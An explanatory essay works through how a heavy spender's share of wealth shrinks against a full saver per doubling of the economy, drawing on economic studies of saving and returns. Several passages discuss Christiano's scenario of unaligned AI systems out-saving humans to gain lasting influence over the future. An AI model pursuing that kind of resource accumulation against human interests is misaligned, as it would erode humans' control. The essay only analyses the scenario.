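# How far a heavier consumer's share of wealth falls before growth reaches physical limits

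## What does it mean for a share of wealth to erode, and why would it ever stop?

A party's share of wealth is the fraction of all wealth that it owns, and its absolute wealth is the amount it owns. A party can grow richer every year while its share falls, if others grow richer faster. Share erosion is a fall in share caused only by a difference in saving. In this case, two parties earn the same return, but one (the consumer) spends part of its income while the other (the saver) reinvests everything, so the consumer's share shrinks.

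In a simple example, an economy consists only of two owners with 100 each, and capital returns 10% a year. The saver reinvests all its income. The consumer spends half, so its consumption fraction, c, is 0.5 and its wealth grows at 5% a year.

| Year | Consumer's wealth | Saver's wealth | Consumer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 163 | 259 | 39% |
| 25 | 339 | 1,083 | 24% |
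| 50 | 1,147 | 11,739 | 9% |

The consumer gets richer every year, and after fifty years its wealth and spending are both more than eleven times what they were at the start. But its share of the total has dropped from half to about an eleventh, and the share ratio, the consumer's wealth divided by the saver's, has dropped from 1 to roughly 0.1. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the wealth is for. Someone who wants food, housing and medicine can ignore the falling share, but it is almost all that matters to someone who wants votes at a shareholders' meeting or a portion of something nobody can make more of, such as land.

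The consumer's share erodes because the saver's wealth compounds. Reinvested income earns more income, which the saver also reinvests. At 10% a year, the saver's wealth doubles in a little over seven years, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. It is more useful to count doublings than years here, because if capital earned nothing, there would be no income to spend or reinvest and the shares would never change. Erosion can stop if the consumer starts saving at the saver's rate or if growth ends, as it must at some point if the resources within reach are finite.

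### Christiano's model of capital accumulation

This question is part of a debate about whether humans would keep their influence alongside AI systems that save more than they do, though the arithmetic is the same if neither party is a machine. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He noted that who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world, but he suspected that the distribution of wealth shortly after human-level AI arrives would matter for much longer.

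In Christiano's model, people produce tomorrow's resources mostly with today's, and by default whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. He tracks the shares held by values rather than owners, because each person has a mixture of aims, some about the distant future and some about the present. An aim "controls" a resource when somebody uses the resource to serve it. People serve their aims for the future by investing. If they invested every resource, the world would grow and the distribution would stay the same. But some resources go to other uses, and the aims behind those uses gradually lose share until very patient values hold the great majority of resources. After that the distribution hardly changes, perhaps until some patient people become less patient. A windfall of 1% of the world's resources would then remain a 1% share for a very long time.

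Christiano calls this model naïve and empirically untenable. If it described the present, long-term investors would dominate the economy and the world would save nearly all of its income, which it does not. He was interested in why the model fails and whether those reasons would still apply with machine intelligence.

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) might use to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources can use an analogous one, with aligned AI planning and acting for them. They would then gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. If the assumption holds, a group that starts with most of the world's resources ends with most of the influence. Christiano offered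 it as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, replied in the comments that it is better understood as something to work towards, since much would have to go right before it became true. One way it could fail is that humans could save as much as an AI does but may not want to. Christiano granted that actors who care less about the long term would end up with less influence over it, but thought this gave unaligned systems only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that humanity could still lose much of what the future might hold because of a one-time advantage.

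### What has held the mechanism back

In Christiano's account, most of the reasons past fortunes did not take over the world's wealth involve people. People are the most important resource, and no amount of wealth today gives its owner control of future people. If 1% of people alive today share some set of values, 1% of their grandchildren may not. Owners also die and leave their wealth to heirs or managers whose aims differ a little from theirs, so the purpose of a fortune drifts even if the fortune survives. Governments also tax large incomes from capital, or confiscate the capital.

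Wages affect the arithmetic most. Someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world product, because most of the product goes to workers. Wages are new income that past savers do not own, and anyone who earns them can save some of them. The two-owner example has no wages. If it did, a consumer with a job could spend all of its capital income and still build up wealth by saving from its wages.

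Inheritance has also broken up large fortunes. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, points out that a tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter of his fortune. If they each have four children, the grandchildren get a sixteenth each, and the great-great-great-grandchildren end up in the middle class. Heirs also squander money, and foundations give it away. The economist Philip Trammell calls such episodes "dissipation shocks" in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks they explain why people who want to accumulate without limit never took over the economy, though such people have always existed. Patel adds that before index funds it was very hard to own a slice of everything, and that a small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value created since. Even an heir who saved every dollar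 would have fallen behind if he owned the wrong firms.

Christiano argues that machine intelligence could undo each of these. If cheap AI pushes human wages below subsistence, humans will matter to the economy only as owners, and owners can eventually choose the values of the machines that do the work. Someone with 1% of all resources would own about 1% of the machines, and so collect about 1% of what used to be wages. An AI manager can share its predecessor's aims exactly and, once technology stabilizes, run indefinitely. The argument about taxes is weaker, because it rests on a guess about politics, while the other points are closer to engineering. Christiano expects that machines able to argue as persuasively as people would win political representation in at least some states, and that there would then be no particular reason for redistribution to disfavour the machines' values.

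Christiano also considered the objection that bad luck could erode an owner's share, since owners never capture everything their capital produces. If the lost goods are destroyed, the losses only lower the growth rate. A world that would grow 2% a year but loses 1% of its goods to accidents grows 1%. If other people gain what the owner loses, then the position that lets them gain it is itself valuable, and in a machine economy an owner can buy that position like any other asset. Neither kind of loss systematically changes anyone's share. Christiano thought the resulting "crystallization of influence" was plausible but far from certain.

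### Hammers, hands and robots

The fullest economic version of the argument is Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir resets it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's argument will probably hold in the future, although it was wrong about the past.

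Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital and labour are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. When the rich accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, each unit of capital earns less and each hour of work earns more. Trammell and Patel compare the rich to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, the price of water falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises. Their combined income drops, and everyone who buys water benefits. Saving by the rich has likewise been partly self-defeating and has raised wages. The evidence for complementarity is fairly strong. Among other things, Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

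When robots can do all the work, capital becomes a substitute for labour. Adding more capital then no longer lowers the return on it in the same way, and the share of total income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel call this full automation. They mean only that production no longer needs human labour and that capital is abundant. People may still work, and wages need not be low.

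What happens to shares after that depends on four conditions. If everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves the same fraction and earns the same interest rate, income inequality settles at some high level. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If taxes are equal and there are no shocks, but some people keep saving more than others, the savers grow richer relative to everyone else without limit, whatever their reason for saving. The difference in saving has to last, because a thrifty generation followed by a spendthrift one gains nothing over its neighbours in the long run. They expect such differences to last longer than they used to, because trusts can already stop heirs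 from spending quickly and AI agents may be much easier to bind to a policy than people are. A family that did spend its wealth would find it essentially impossible to recover, because it would have no wages to save.

Trammell and Patel doubt that returns would be equal. The rich can already buy into fast-growing private firms closed to small investors, and the fraction of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Unequal returns would add to the heavier consumer's losses if the saver is the larger investor, and offset them if the consumer is. Alexander assumes instead that everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns about the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed while the economy soars. That result also depends on people saving at similar rates. With his own figures, which include a deliberately extreme return of a thousandfold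 a year, a person who invests half of a $50,000 basic income has $25 million when the second year begins, while a neighbour who saved nothing has only the next $50,000 payment.

### How far the brake has to come off

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but disputes that it follows that capital will take all of it. For labour's share to reach zero, he argues, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which humans have even a comparative advantage, or capital must accumulate without bound. Unbounded accumulation requires the return on capital, after wear and tear, to stay forever above what savers demand for waiting (he suggests 3% to 5% a year), however much capital accumulates. Scarce land could prevent that. Rapid progress could too, because the advances that let machines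 replace workers also make existing machines obsolete, and owners have to recover that loss before they gain anything. Capital's share of income might instead level off at 60% or 70%.

This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share of income vanishes, but a weaker one to the claim that a heavy consumer's share of wealth erodes, which doesn't require labour's share to reach zero. When capital receives 70% of income, wages still let a heavy consumer make up some lost ground, but much less than when wages were most of income.

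Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, raises a different doubt in the interview with Patel. Imas holds that few people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, and that historically the titans of industry got rich, wanted admiration, and built libraries. Patel replies that a few exceptions are enough, because their part of the economy grows faster than the rest. Imas had no answer to that version of the argument, and it is hard to see one within the model, where a saver who starts with a small share of the wealth ends up with most of it if growth lasts long enough.

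Current statistics give only a hint of whether labour is losing its hold on income, though it still receives about half. The latest figure is in the title of a US Bureau of Labor Statistics release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses another measure and puts employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The decline began well before capable AI, and in the speech Reuters covered, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Imas mentions research in which the decline disappears when accounting rules are held constant.

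If it does happen, the share that a consumer keeps depends on its consumption rule and on how many more times the economy can double before it reaches physical limits. The consumption rule is how much of its income the consumer spends, and whether that fraction changes as it grows richer. A party that spends a fixed sum out of a growing income comes to resemble a saver, because the fraction it spends keeps falling. The calculation also assumes that ownership is secure, since a party may lose its share without spending anything if others can tax away or seize its property.

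## How much share is lost with each doubling of the economy?

When both parties earn the same return r and the consumption fraction c stays fixed, the saver's wealth grows at rate r and the consumer's at (1 − c)r.

It helps to use the saver's wealth as the clock. In the time the saver takes to double its wealth once, the consumer's wealth grows by a factor of 2^(1−c), because it grows (1 − c) times as fast. After n reinvestment doublings the saver has 2^n times what it started with, and the consumer has 2^((1−c)n) times. Dividing the consumer's factor by the saver's gives the change in the share ratio:

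share ratio after n doublings = starting share ratio × 2^(−cn)

For a given c, each doubling of the economy reduces the ratio by the same percentage. The reduction is 6.7% if c is 10%, 12.9% if c is 20%, and 29.3% if c is 50%.

The return r drops out of the formula, even if it varies over time. Over any short stretch, the logarithm of the saver's wealth rises by r times the length of the stretch, and the logarithm of the consumer's wealth rises by (1 − c) times that amount. Adding up the stretches gives the same proportion for the whole period, so the loss depends on the number of doublings, not on how many years they take. If c is 20%, ten doublings leave the ratio at a quarter of its starting value, whether they take about 350 years at 2% a year or 10 years at 70%.

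The formula assumes that both parties spend and reinvest continuously. If they settle accounts once a year instead, the heavier consumer loses slightly less share. The two owners who started with 100 each have a share ratio of 0.098 after fifty years of annual compounding, against 0.092 from the formula. The difference is larger at high returns. At a return of 100% a year, each doubling multiplies the ratio by 0.75 with annual accounting and by 0.71 with continuous accounting.

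*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a study of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, gives an example with two countries of equal size. Both have a full-reinvestment growth rate of 0.80 a year, but one saves everything and the other saves half. Binder says that after two years the full saver will have twice the production of the other. The exact ratio is e^0.8, or about 2.2, because the full saver has grown almost fivefold and the half-saver a little more than twofold. The formula gives the same ratio for the 2.3 reinvestment doublings in those two years. At 2% a year, the same gap would take eighty years to develop.

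Binder concludes that when returns are this high, a firm, country or person can overtake less aggressive investors within a few years. That is right for rivals of similar size, but a saver that starts with 1% of the wealth would need eleven or twelve years at the same growth rate to catch a consumer that spends half its income, and about 57 years to catch one that spends a tenth.

### A consumer that starts with 99%

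The table applies the formula to a consumer that starts with 99% of all wealth and a saver that starts with the other 1%. Thirteen and 44 are low and high figures for the number of doublings left before growth reaches physical limits. Parity means the two own equal amounts.

| Consumption fraction c | Share after 13 reinvestment doublings | Share after 44 | Doublings to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
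| 10% | 98% | 82% | 66 |
| 20% | 94% | 18% | 33 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.002% | 13 |

The heavier consumer's share equals the share ratio divided by one plus the ratio. With c at 10%, the ratio falls from 99 to 40.2 after thirteen doublings, which gives a share of 40.2/41.2, or 98%. After n doublings the ratio is 99 × 2^(−cn), so the two shares are equal when n is log2(99)/c, or 6.63/c.

The consumer's share falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, following the same logistic curve that describes how a new product displaces an old one. A consumer with share S that spends a fraction c of its income loses about 0.69 × c × S × (1 − S) per doubling. If it starts with 99% and spends a tenth of its income, it loses 0.07 of a percentage point in the first doubling, but 1.7 points per doubling near parity. Early losses are a poor guide to later ones. After ten doublings, this consumer still owns 98%,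 but the ratio of its share to everyone else's has halved.

A small change in spending can also have a large effect, because c is in the exponent. Over 13 doublings, it hardly matters whether the consumer spends 10% or 20%. Over 44 doublings, a consumer who spends 10% keeps most of the world's wealth, while one who spends 20% keeps less than a fifth of it.

### Physical limits apply to combined wealth

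So far n has counted doublings of the saver's wealth. But a physical limit applies to everything both parties build, so it limits their combined wealth. At the start the slower-growing consumer owns nearly all of that total, so the total grows more slowly than the saver's wealth. By the time the whole economy has doubled 44 times, the saver's wealth has doubled more than 44 times, and the consumer has lost more share than the table above shows.

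If total wealth starts at 1 and c is 10%, the number of reinvestment doublings before the limit is the n that solves

0.01 × 2^n + 0.99 × 2^(0.9n) = 2^44

The first term is the saver's wealth and the second is the consumer's. A numerical solution gives n of about 48.5, and the consumer ends with 77% instead of 82%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Consumption fraction c | Saver's doublings when the economy has doubled 13 times | Consumer's share | Saver's doublings when the economy has doubled 44 times | Consumer's share |
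|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.4 | 97% | 48.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 16.1 | 91% | 50.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 19.5 | 10% | 50.6 | 0.0002% |

The correction is trivial for a light spender with a near limit, but very large for a consumer that spends half its income, where it lowers the share left after 13 doublings from 52% to 10%. When the saver has doubled 13 times, the economy has doubled only about 7.4 times, and the saver is by then large enough to drive most of the more than five doublings that remain.

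While the consumer still owns nearly everything, each doubling of the whole economy multiplies the share ratio by 2^(−c/(1−c)). If c is 50%, each doubling halves the ratio. Once the saver owns nearly everything, the economy and the saver's wealth double together, so the original formula applies again. The correction is limited because, if growth stops after the economy has doubled 44 times, the saver's initial 1% can double at most about 50.6 times before it alone would equal the whole economy.

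Parity also takes fewer doublings of the whole economy when c is higher. It takes about 61 if c is 10%, 27 or 28 if c is 20%, and fewer than 8 if c is 50%.

### When both parties spend, or their returns differ

Few owners reinvest everything. If the thriftier party also spends part of its income, only the difference between the two fractions matters, and the exponent becomes −(c1 − c2)n, where n is the number of doublings that full reinvestment would have produced. For each of those n doublings, a consumer that spends 50% against a rival that spends 40% falls behind by as much as one that spends 10% against a full saver. But the rival now grows at only 60% of the full rate, so each time the rival's wealth actually doubles, the consumer falls behind by as much as if it were spending 17% against a full saver.

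The assumption of equal returns matters more. Suppose the saver earns 10% a year and the consumer 9%, perhaps because the consumer pays higher fees or cannot buy the best assets. If the consumer spends a tenth of its income, its wealth grows at 8.1%, or 81% of the saver's rate, so it loses share as fast as a consumer that earns 10% and spends 19% of its income. If it starts with 99% of all wealth, its share falls to 23% after 44 reinvestment doublings, compared with 82% if returns were equal.

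If the consumer's return is lower than the saver's by a fraction g, the formula works with 1 − (1 − c)(1 − g) in place of c. A higher return can offset spending. To hold its share against a saver that spends nothing, a consumer that spends 10% of its return needs a return about 11% higher than the saver's (11.1% a year against 10%), and one that spends half needs a return twice as high.

Long-run wealth depends on the compound return, which can be well below the average return. An investor who gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5% a year but ends with 10% less than at the start. So two parties with the same average return and the same saving rate can end up with different shares of wealth if one of them takes too much risk. Taking too little risk is also costly, because safe assets usually earn less.

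Trammell and Patel use a result about the Kelly rule, the investment strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same assets, then under some technical conditions the people who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. A thrifty party that invests badly may therefore never gain the share given by the formula.

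### Depreciation and technical progress

The formula holds only if r is the return after wear and tear and c is a fraction of that net income. Suppose a machine earns 15% of its value in a year and loses 5% to wear, for a net return of 10%. If its owner spends 20% of the net income, their wealth grows at 8%, but if they spend 20% of the gross income, it grows at only 7%, the same as if c were 30%.

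The gap between the share of gross income spent and the share of net income spent is wider for capital that wears out quickly. Trammell and Patel say the usual rule of thumb for depreciation was 5% to 10% a year, and they cite an estimate of 30% for the graphics chips that run AI. If those chips return 10% net, an owner who spends 20% of gross income is spending 80% of net income. The gap is much smaller at very high returns. With a net return of 80% and depreciation of 10%, an owner who spends 20% of gross income is spending 22.5% of net income.

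Economists have argued about the same ambiguity in Piketty's work. Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?*, object that he holds the net saving rate constant as growth falls, which forces the gross saving rate up to levels that are hard to justify. A fixed c is similarly doubtful when returns are low, because as the net return approaches zero, a consumer would have to cut its spending towards zero too, however rich it is. Few owners would do that, so their share would probably fall faster than the formula predicts as growth nears its end.

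If technical progress raises the return on capital, doublings come sooner, but each one reduces the heavier consumer's share by as much as before. If it instead makes everything people already own more valuable, both parties' wealth rises by the same factor and the ratio of their shares doesn't change. If ten of an economy's 44 doublings came from this kind of revaluation, only the other 34 would reduce the heavier consumer's share.

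This holds only if the consumer doesn't spend its gains. Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2019), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, found that Norwegian households mostly don't spend theirs. They used tax and property records covering every household in Norway from 2005 to 2015 and measured saving with and without capital gains. When capital gains were excluded, the typical saving rate was about 7% for almost all households with positive wealth. When they were included, the rate rose with wealth, from around zero for households with no net wealth to 35% for the richest 1%. Wealthier households held on to shares and housing as prices rose and consumed very little of the gain. Since the formula covers growth in wealth from any source, c should be a fraction of income including capital gains. By that measure, the wealthy spend a much smaller share of their income than they do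 when capital gains are left out.

Rising asset prices leave wealth shares unchanged only if everyone's assets rise by the same proportion. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2025), in *The distribution of capital gains in the United States*, find that 45% of capital gains go to the richest 1% and 76% to the richest 10%. Those figures don't show that shares changed, because a group with 45% of the assets would receive 45% of the gains from a uniform rise. Their more relevant finding is that richer people earned higher returns on their housing and owned businesses that sold for higher multiples.

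### How much do saving rates and returns differ in practice?

The most detailed evidence on long-run saving also comes from Norway. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* (Hubmer et al., 2026) uses wealth and income records for the whole population from 1993 to 2019. It sorts households by age and wealth and traces each group back up to 26 years. By their early fifties, the richest 0.1% had saved around 80% of everything they had received since the records began, counting capital gains as income. Households between the middle and the top quarter had saved around 20%.

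Looking backwards exaggerates the difference, since people who save a lot are more likely to end up rich. So the study also sorted people by their wealth at the start and followed them forwards. Those who began in the top 0.1% saved up to 80% of their income, while those who began in the bottom three-quarters saved 25% to 30%. The gap was smaller this way but still large, and it lasted for most of a working life.

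These are fractions of all income, whereas c is a fraction of capital income. For the very rich the difference is small, because income from businesses and shares makes up about 88% of their lifetime resources. If they save 80% of their income, their c is roughly 20%. The saving rate of a household that lives on wages does not determine its c.

American evidence points the same way, though it measures saving less directly. *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) estimates each group's saving both by subtracting its consumption from its income and by tracking changes in its wealth after removing the effect of asset prices. It finds that the top 1% saved about 3% of national income more per year after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s, while saving by the bottom 90% had fallen since the early 1980s. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2025)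 cites a later version of that work in which the saving rate of the top 1% rose from about 43% to over 54% of disposable income.

Much of the extra saving was lent to the government and to other households and did not raise investment. Shares of wealth can therefore change even when investment doesn't rise. A household that borrows to spend more than its income has a c above 100%, so its wealth falls along with its share.

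The difference may be confined to the highest earners. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared American households' wealth in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. Only the top 10% or 20% of earners had consistently accumulated more wealth relative to those earnings. Leaving out unrealised capital gains reduced the difference but didn't remove it, so "saving by holding" is probably only part of the explanation.

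It is less clear whether the difference would persist as fortunes grew much larger. The standard economic model, with constant returns and preferences, predicts that very rich households eventually spend more than their income. In practice they don't, and newer theories try to explain why. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (Ma and Toda, 2021) shows that when returns are uncertain and people are moderately averse to risk, the saving rate can approach 100% as wealth grows, even if everyone has the same ordinary preferences. In that case c would fall as a party got richer, and a fixed c would overstate the party's losses.

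Returns on wealth differ at least as much as saving rates. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used twelve years of tax records covering all Norwegian taxpayers. The average annual return was 18 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile of net worth than at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Some of that gap reflects the cost of debt among people with little or no net wealth, so it overstates the difference between two people who both have substantial wealth.

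They also found lasting individual differences in return, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, after allowing for luck, current wealth and the riskiness of each person's assets. The average real return was only 3.8%, so these differences can easily outweigh a moderate difference in spending. They appeared even in government-insured deposit accounts, where no one is taking extra risk.

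Hubmer and colleagues find that, among households in their early fifties, higher saving rates account for 39% of the wealth gap between the richest 0.1% and the middle, inheritance for 33%, higher returns for 25%, and labour income for the small remainder. They calculate these shares by replacing one factor at a time with its average for the middle group, ignoring how people would have changed their behaviour in response. The results are still decent evidence that thrift matters at least as much as investment skill, even at the very top.

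In the same Norwegian data, however, wealth becomes less concentrated as a generation ages. The richest 1% of an age group own close to half of its wealth at age 25, but less than a fifth at 50. Everyone else has spent those years earning wages and buying homes. Income from work makes up 80% to 90% of lifetime resources for the bottom 90%, enough to outweigh large differences in saving and returns. The formula leaves out wages, so it describes what would happen if they became unimportant.

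An advantage in returns may also fade. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models households whose returns differ by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each year, 92% of any advantage carries over to the next, which is in line with studies of real households. At that rate, an advantage halves in a little over eight years. If a household starts 5 points ahead, its wealth relative to that of an average household with the same saving rate would eventually grow by a factor of about 1.9. If the advantage never faded, the household would gain that much in about thirteen years and keep gaining.

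## Is the loss a single reduction or does it keep compounding?

A heavier consumer that always spends the same fraction of its income loses share with every doubling of the economy. But Christiano described the loss as a one-time advantage for whoever cares more about the long run. In his example, humans own 99% of resources and devote a tenth of them to the long-run future, while an AI owns the other 1% and devotes all of it. The AI ends up with about 10% of the influence over the future instead of 1%.

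Humans devote a tenth of their 99 units, or 9.9, to the future, compared with the AI's 1, so the AI's share of the resources serving the future is 1/10.9, or 9.2%. That ratio holds through any number of doublings only if humans set the tenth aside once, at the start, and reinvest everything it earns. The other 89.1 units pay for whatever else people want. Even if people spend only the income from those units, the units stop growing, and after the reinvested resources have doubled ten times, they make up less than 1% of all resources.

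The result is very different if humans save a tenth of each year's income instead of a tenth of their starting wealth. They then consume 90% of their income, and after 13 reinvestment doublings they own 3% of everything and the AI owns 97%.

### Four ways to spend

The table compares four rules for a consumer that starts with wealth W, equal to 99% of all wealth, and earns 5% a year. In the last column, the consumer sets aside half of its wealth in the first row and spends half of its first-year income in the other rows.

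| Consumption rule | Share ratio is multiplied by | Share after 13 reinvestment doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside a fraction s of wealth once, reinvest all its income, spend the rest | s | 98% |
| Spend a fixed sum C every year | 1 − C/(rW), after a few doublings | 98% |
| Spend a fixed fraction m of wealth every year | e^(−mT) after T years | 52% |
| Spend a fixed fraction c of income | 2^(−cn) after n doublings | 52% |

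Spending a fixed sum C every year has the same long-run effect as setting aside part of one's wealth at the start. At a rate of return r, a fund of C/r earns exactly C a year, so the consumer can live on that fund forever and reinvest everything the rest of their wealth earns, which then grows as fast as the saver's wealth. Christiano's example therefore also describes humans who spend the same amount every year, equal to nine tenths of their first year's income.

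This reduction happens over a few doublings of the saver's wealth. A consumer whose fixed spending starts at half its income loses a quarter of its share ratio after one doubling and 48% after five, and it never loses more than half. But if its fixed spending is larger than its income, the consumer has to sell capital. If it spends 110% of its first-year income every year, it has nothing left after about three and a half doublings.

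The loss can level off even if spending rises, as long as spending grows more slowly than the rate of return. If spending grows by 2% a year while capital earns 5%, the fund needed to cover it is C/0.03 instead of C/0.05, and the consumer in the table ends with 94% instead of 98%. The loss compounds if spending keeps pace with wealth instead of becoming negligible beside it.

American charitable foundations have to follow something close to the third rule. As Trammell and Patel note, the law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If a foundation spends exactly 5%, its wealth relative to a full saver's halves every 14 years. At a steady return, spending a fixed fraction of wealth is the same as spending a fixed fraction of income, which is why the last two rows of the table agree. The two rules differ once the return changes, since 2.5% of wealth is half of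 income at a 5% return but a quarter at 10%.

### Which rule would a person choose?

The standard economic model of saving, which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928, describes someone who plans their spending to get the most total satisfaction over a very long future. Two numbers describe the person's tastes. Impatience, p, is the yearly rate at which satisfaction counts for less merely because it comes later. The other, h, measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about h%.

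Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, give the condition for the best plan, where g is the growth rate of consumption:

r = p + hg, or equivalently g = (r − p)/h

Someone who puts off spending a dollar for a year earns r on it. They value a dollar spent next year less by p because they have to wait for it, and by a further hg because they will be richer by then. They would do better to save more if r were larger than p + hg, and to spend more if it were smaller.

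For someone with no wages and a steady return, wealth grows at the same rate as consumption. The person therefore spends the difference between r and g, which as a fraction of income is

c = 1 − 1/h + p/(hr)

If h is 1, people spend a fraction p of their wealth each year whatever the return. If h is 2, they spend about half their income, or slightly more because they are impatient. So people with the same kind of plan can follow quite different rules from the table, depending on how quickly they tire of extra consumption.

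Suppose an investment multiplies money tenfold by the time its owner is ten times as rich. If h is 1, each later dollar is worth a tenth of a dollar today, so the owner gains nothing by waiting. A higher return would grow the money more, but it would also make the future richer, and the two effects cancel. If h is 2, each later dollar is worth only a hundredth of a dollar today, so all ten are worth ten cents and the owner does better to spend more now. A high h therefore raises consumption today when the future will be rich.

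If h is below 1, higher returns make people spend less. Someone with an h of 0.9 and impatience of 1% a year spends 11% of their income when capital earns 5%, 3% when it earns 8%, and nothing when it earns 10%. At still higher returns, the formula gives a growth rate above r, which no investor can achieve. There is then no best plan, because delaying spending for another year is always better. In practice, such a person would save everything for as long as growth lasted.

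The model also separates two sources of loss. Against a saver that spends nothing, n doublings over T years multiply the consumer's share ratio by

2^(−(1 − 1/h)n) × e^(−pT/h)

When h is above 1, the consumer loses share with every doubling. Impatience costs it share with every year.

If both parties plan in this way and have the same h, the loss depends only on the difference in their impatience, not on the number of doublings. With h at 1.35 and a gap in impatience of one percentage point, the ratio of the less patient party's share to the other's halves about every 94 years. For the loss to compound with every doubling, the saver has to tire of extra wealth more slowly than the consumer does. Patel gives a reason to expect this of AI systems, which is that firms and agents that want to grow will tend to become more common than those that don't.

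### How large is h?

*The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the relevant estimates of h at about 1 to 2. One of its sources is Drupp and colleagues' survey of more than 200 experts on how governments should value the distant future. The experts' most common answer for h was 1, and the average was 1.35. For impatience, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% a year and the average 1.1%.

The two most common answers can't both describe the same person, because someone with h at 1 and no impatience would never spend anything. But the experts were recommending values for public policy, and most of them didn't derive their recommended discount rates from the simple Ramsey formula.

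Studies of people's behavior point to a higher h. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates from 169 studies of how willing people are to shift spending over time. In Ramsey's model this willingness equals 1/h, the number of percentage points by which consumption growth rises when the return rises by one point. Researchers tended to leave out negative and insignificant results, which raised the average estimate by about 0.5. After correcting for this, Havranek found an average of 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own assets, which implies an h between 2.5 and 3.3. He considers values above 0.8, which correspond to an h below 1.25, inconsistent with most of the evidence.

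The choice matters enormously over many doublings. The next table leaves out impatience and again starts the consumer at 99%.

| h | Fraction of income spent | Share after 13 reinvestment doublings | Share after 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1.35 | 26% | 91% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 52% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 67% | 20% | 0.00001% |

So whether the consumer ends up with nearly everything or almost nothing can depend on whether h is 1 or 1.35, and nobody has measured h that precisely. The behavioural estimates are also based on responses to ordinary interest rates, and people might respond quite differently to a return of 50% a year.

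Simple models use the same number for people's aversion to risk and their desire to spread spending evenly over time, but the two are separate. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, in *Relative Risk Aversion*, reviewed studies that distinguish them and found a corrected average for risk aversion of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. Those figures don't measure how evenly people want to spread their spending when growth is certain. When growth is uncertain, cautious people save more in case things go badly. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that the average effect worldwide is equivalent to lowering p by one percentage point.

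Estimates of p vary even more than estimates of h. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova found a corrected average of 33% a year in laboratory and field experiments. With h at 1, someone that impatient would spend a third of their wealth every year, and few large fortunes would survive such spending. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that p could also be high for a better reason than impatience. People have less reason to save if war, political upheaval or extinction may prevent them from enjoying their savings, and those risks might be high during a period of rapid AI-driven growth.

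### Why the very rich save more than the model predicts

The richest Norwegian households save roughly 80% of their income, counting capital gains. Ramsey's model predicts this rate only if h is about 1.25 or lower, which is at the very edge of what Havranek thinks plausible. Either very rich people have unusual tastes, or they save for reasons the model leaves out.

The second explanation seems more likely. Patel mentions that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial-arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it compounds. He could have the company pay out far more in dividends but doesn't. An owner like that has more than enough to live on and lets the rest accumulate. His spending may be enormous by ordinary standards, but it is closer to a fixed sum than a fixed fraction of his income.

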